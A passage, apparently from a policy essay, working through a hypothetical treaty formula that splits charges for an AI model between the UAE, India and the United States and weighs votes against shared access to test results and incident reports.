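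The UAE's charge would fall from 20 units to 10, plus an amount for its own use of the model. The formula alone would give the UAE no new power over OpenAI, so it would still rely on its control of the site for leverage. But the treaty body could bill OpenAI directly for the UAE's share, so that a small host wouldn't have to collect money from a company protected by a much stronger government.

India would receive a charge of 7.5 units, compared with none under the territorial rule. It would have no reason to agree without something in return, much as European governments refused responsibility for Chinese factories they could not regulate. A treaty could offer votes in proportion to the charge, but India would then have only 7.5% of the votes and the United States 45%. India would benefit more from the right to see the same test results and incident reports as every other member, regardless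 of its share of the charge.
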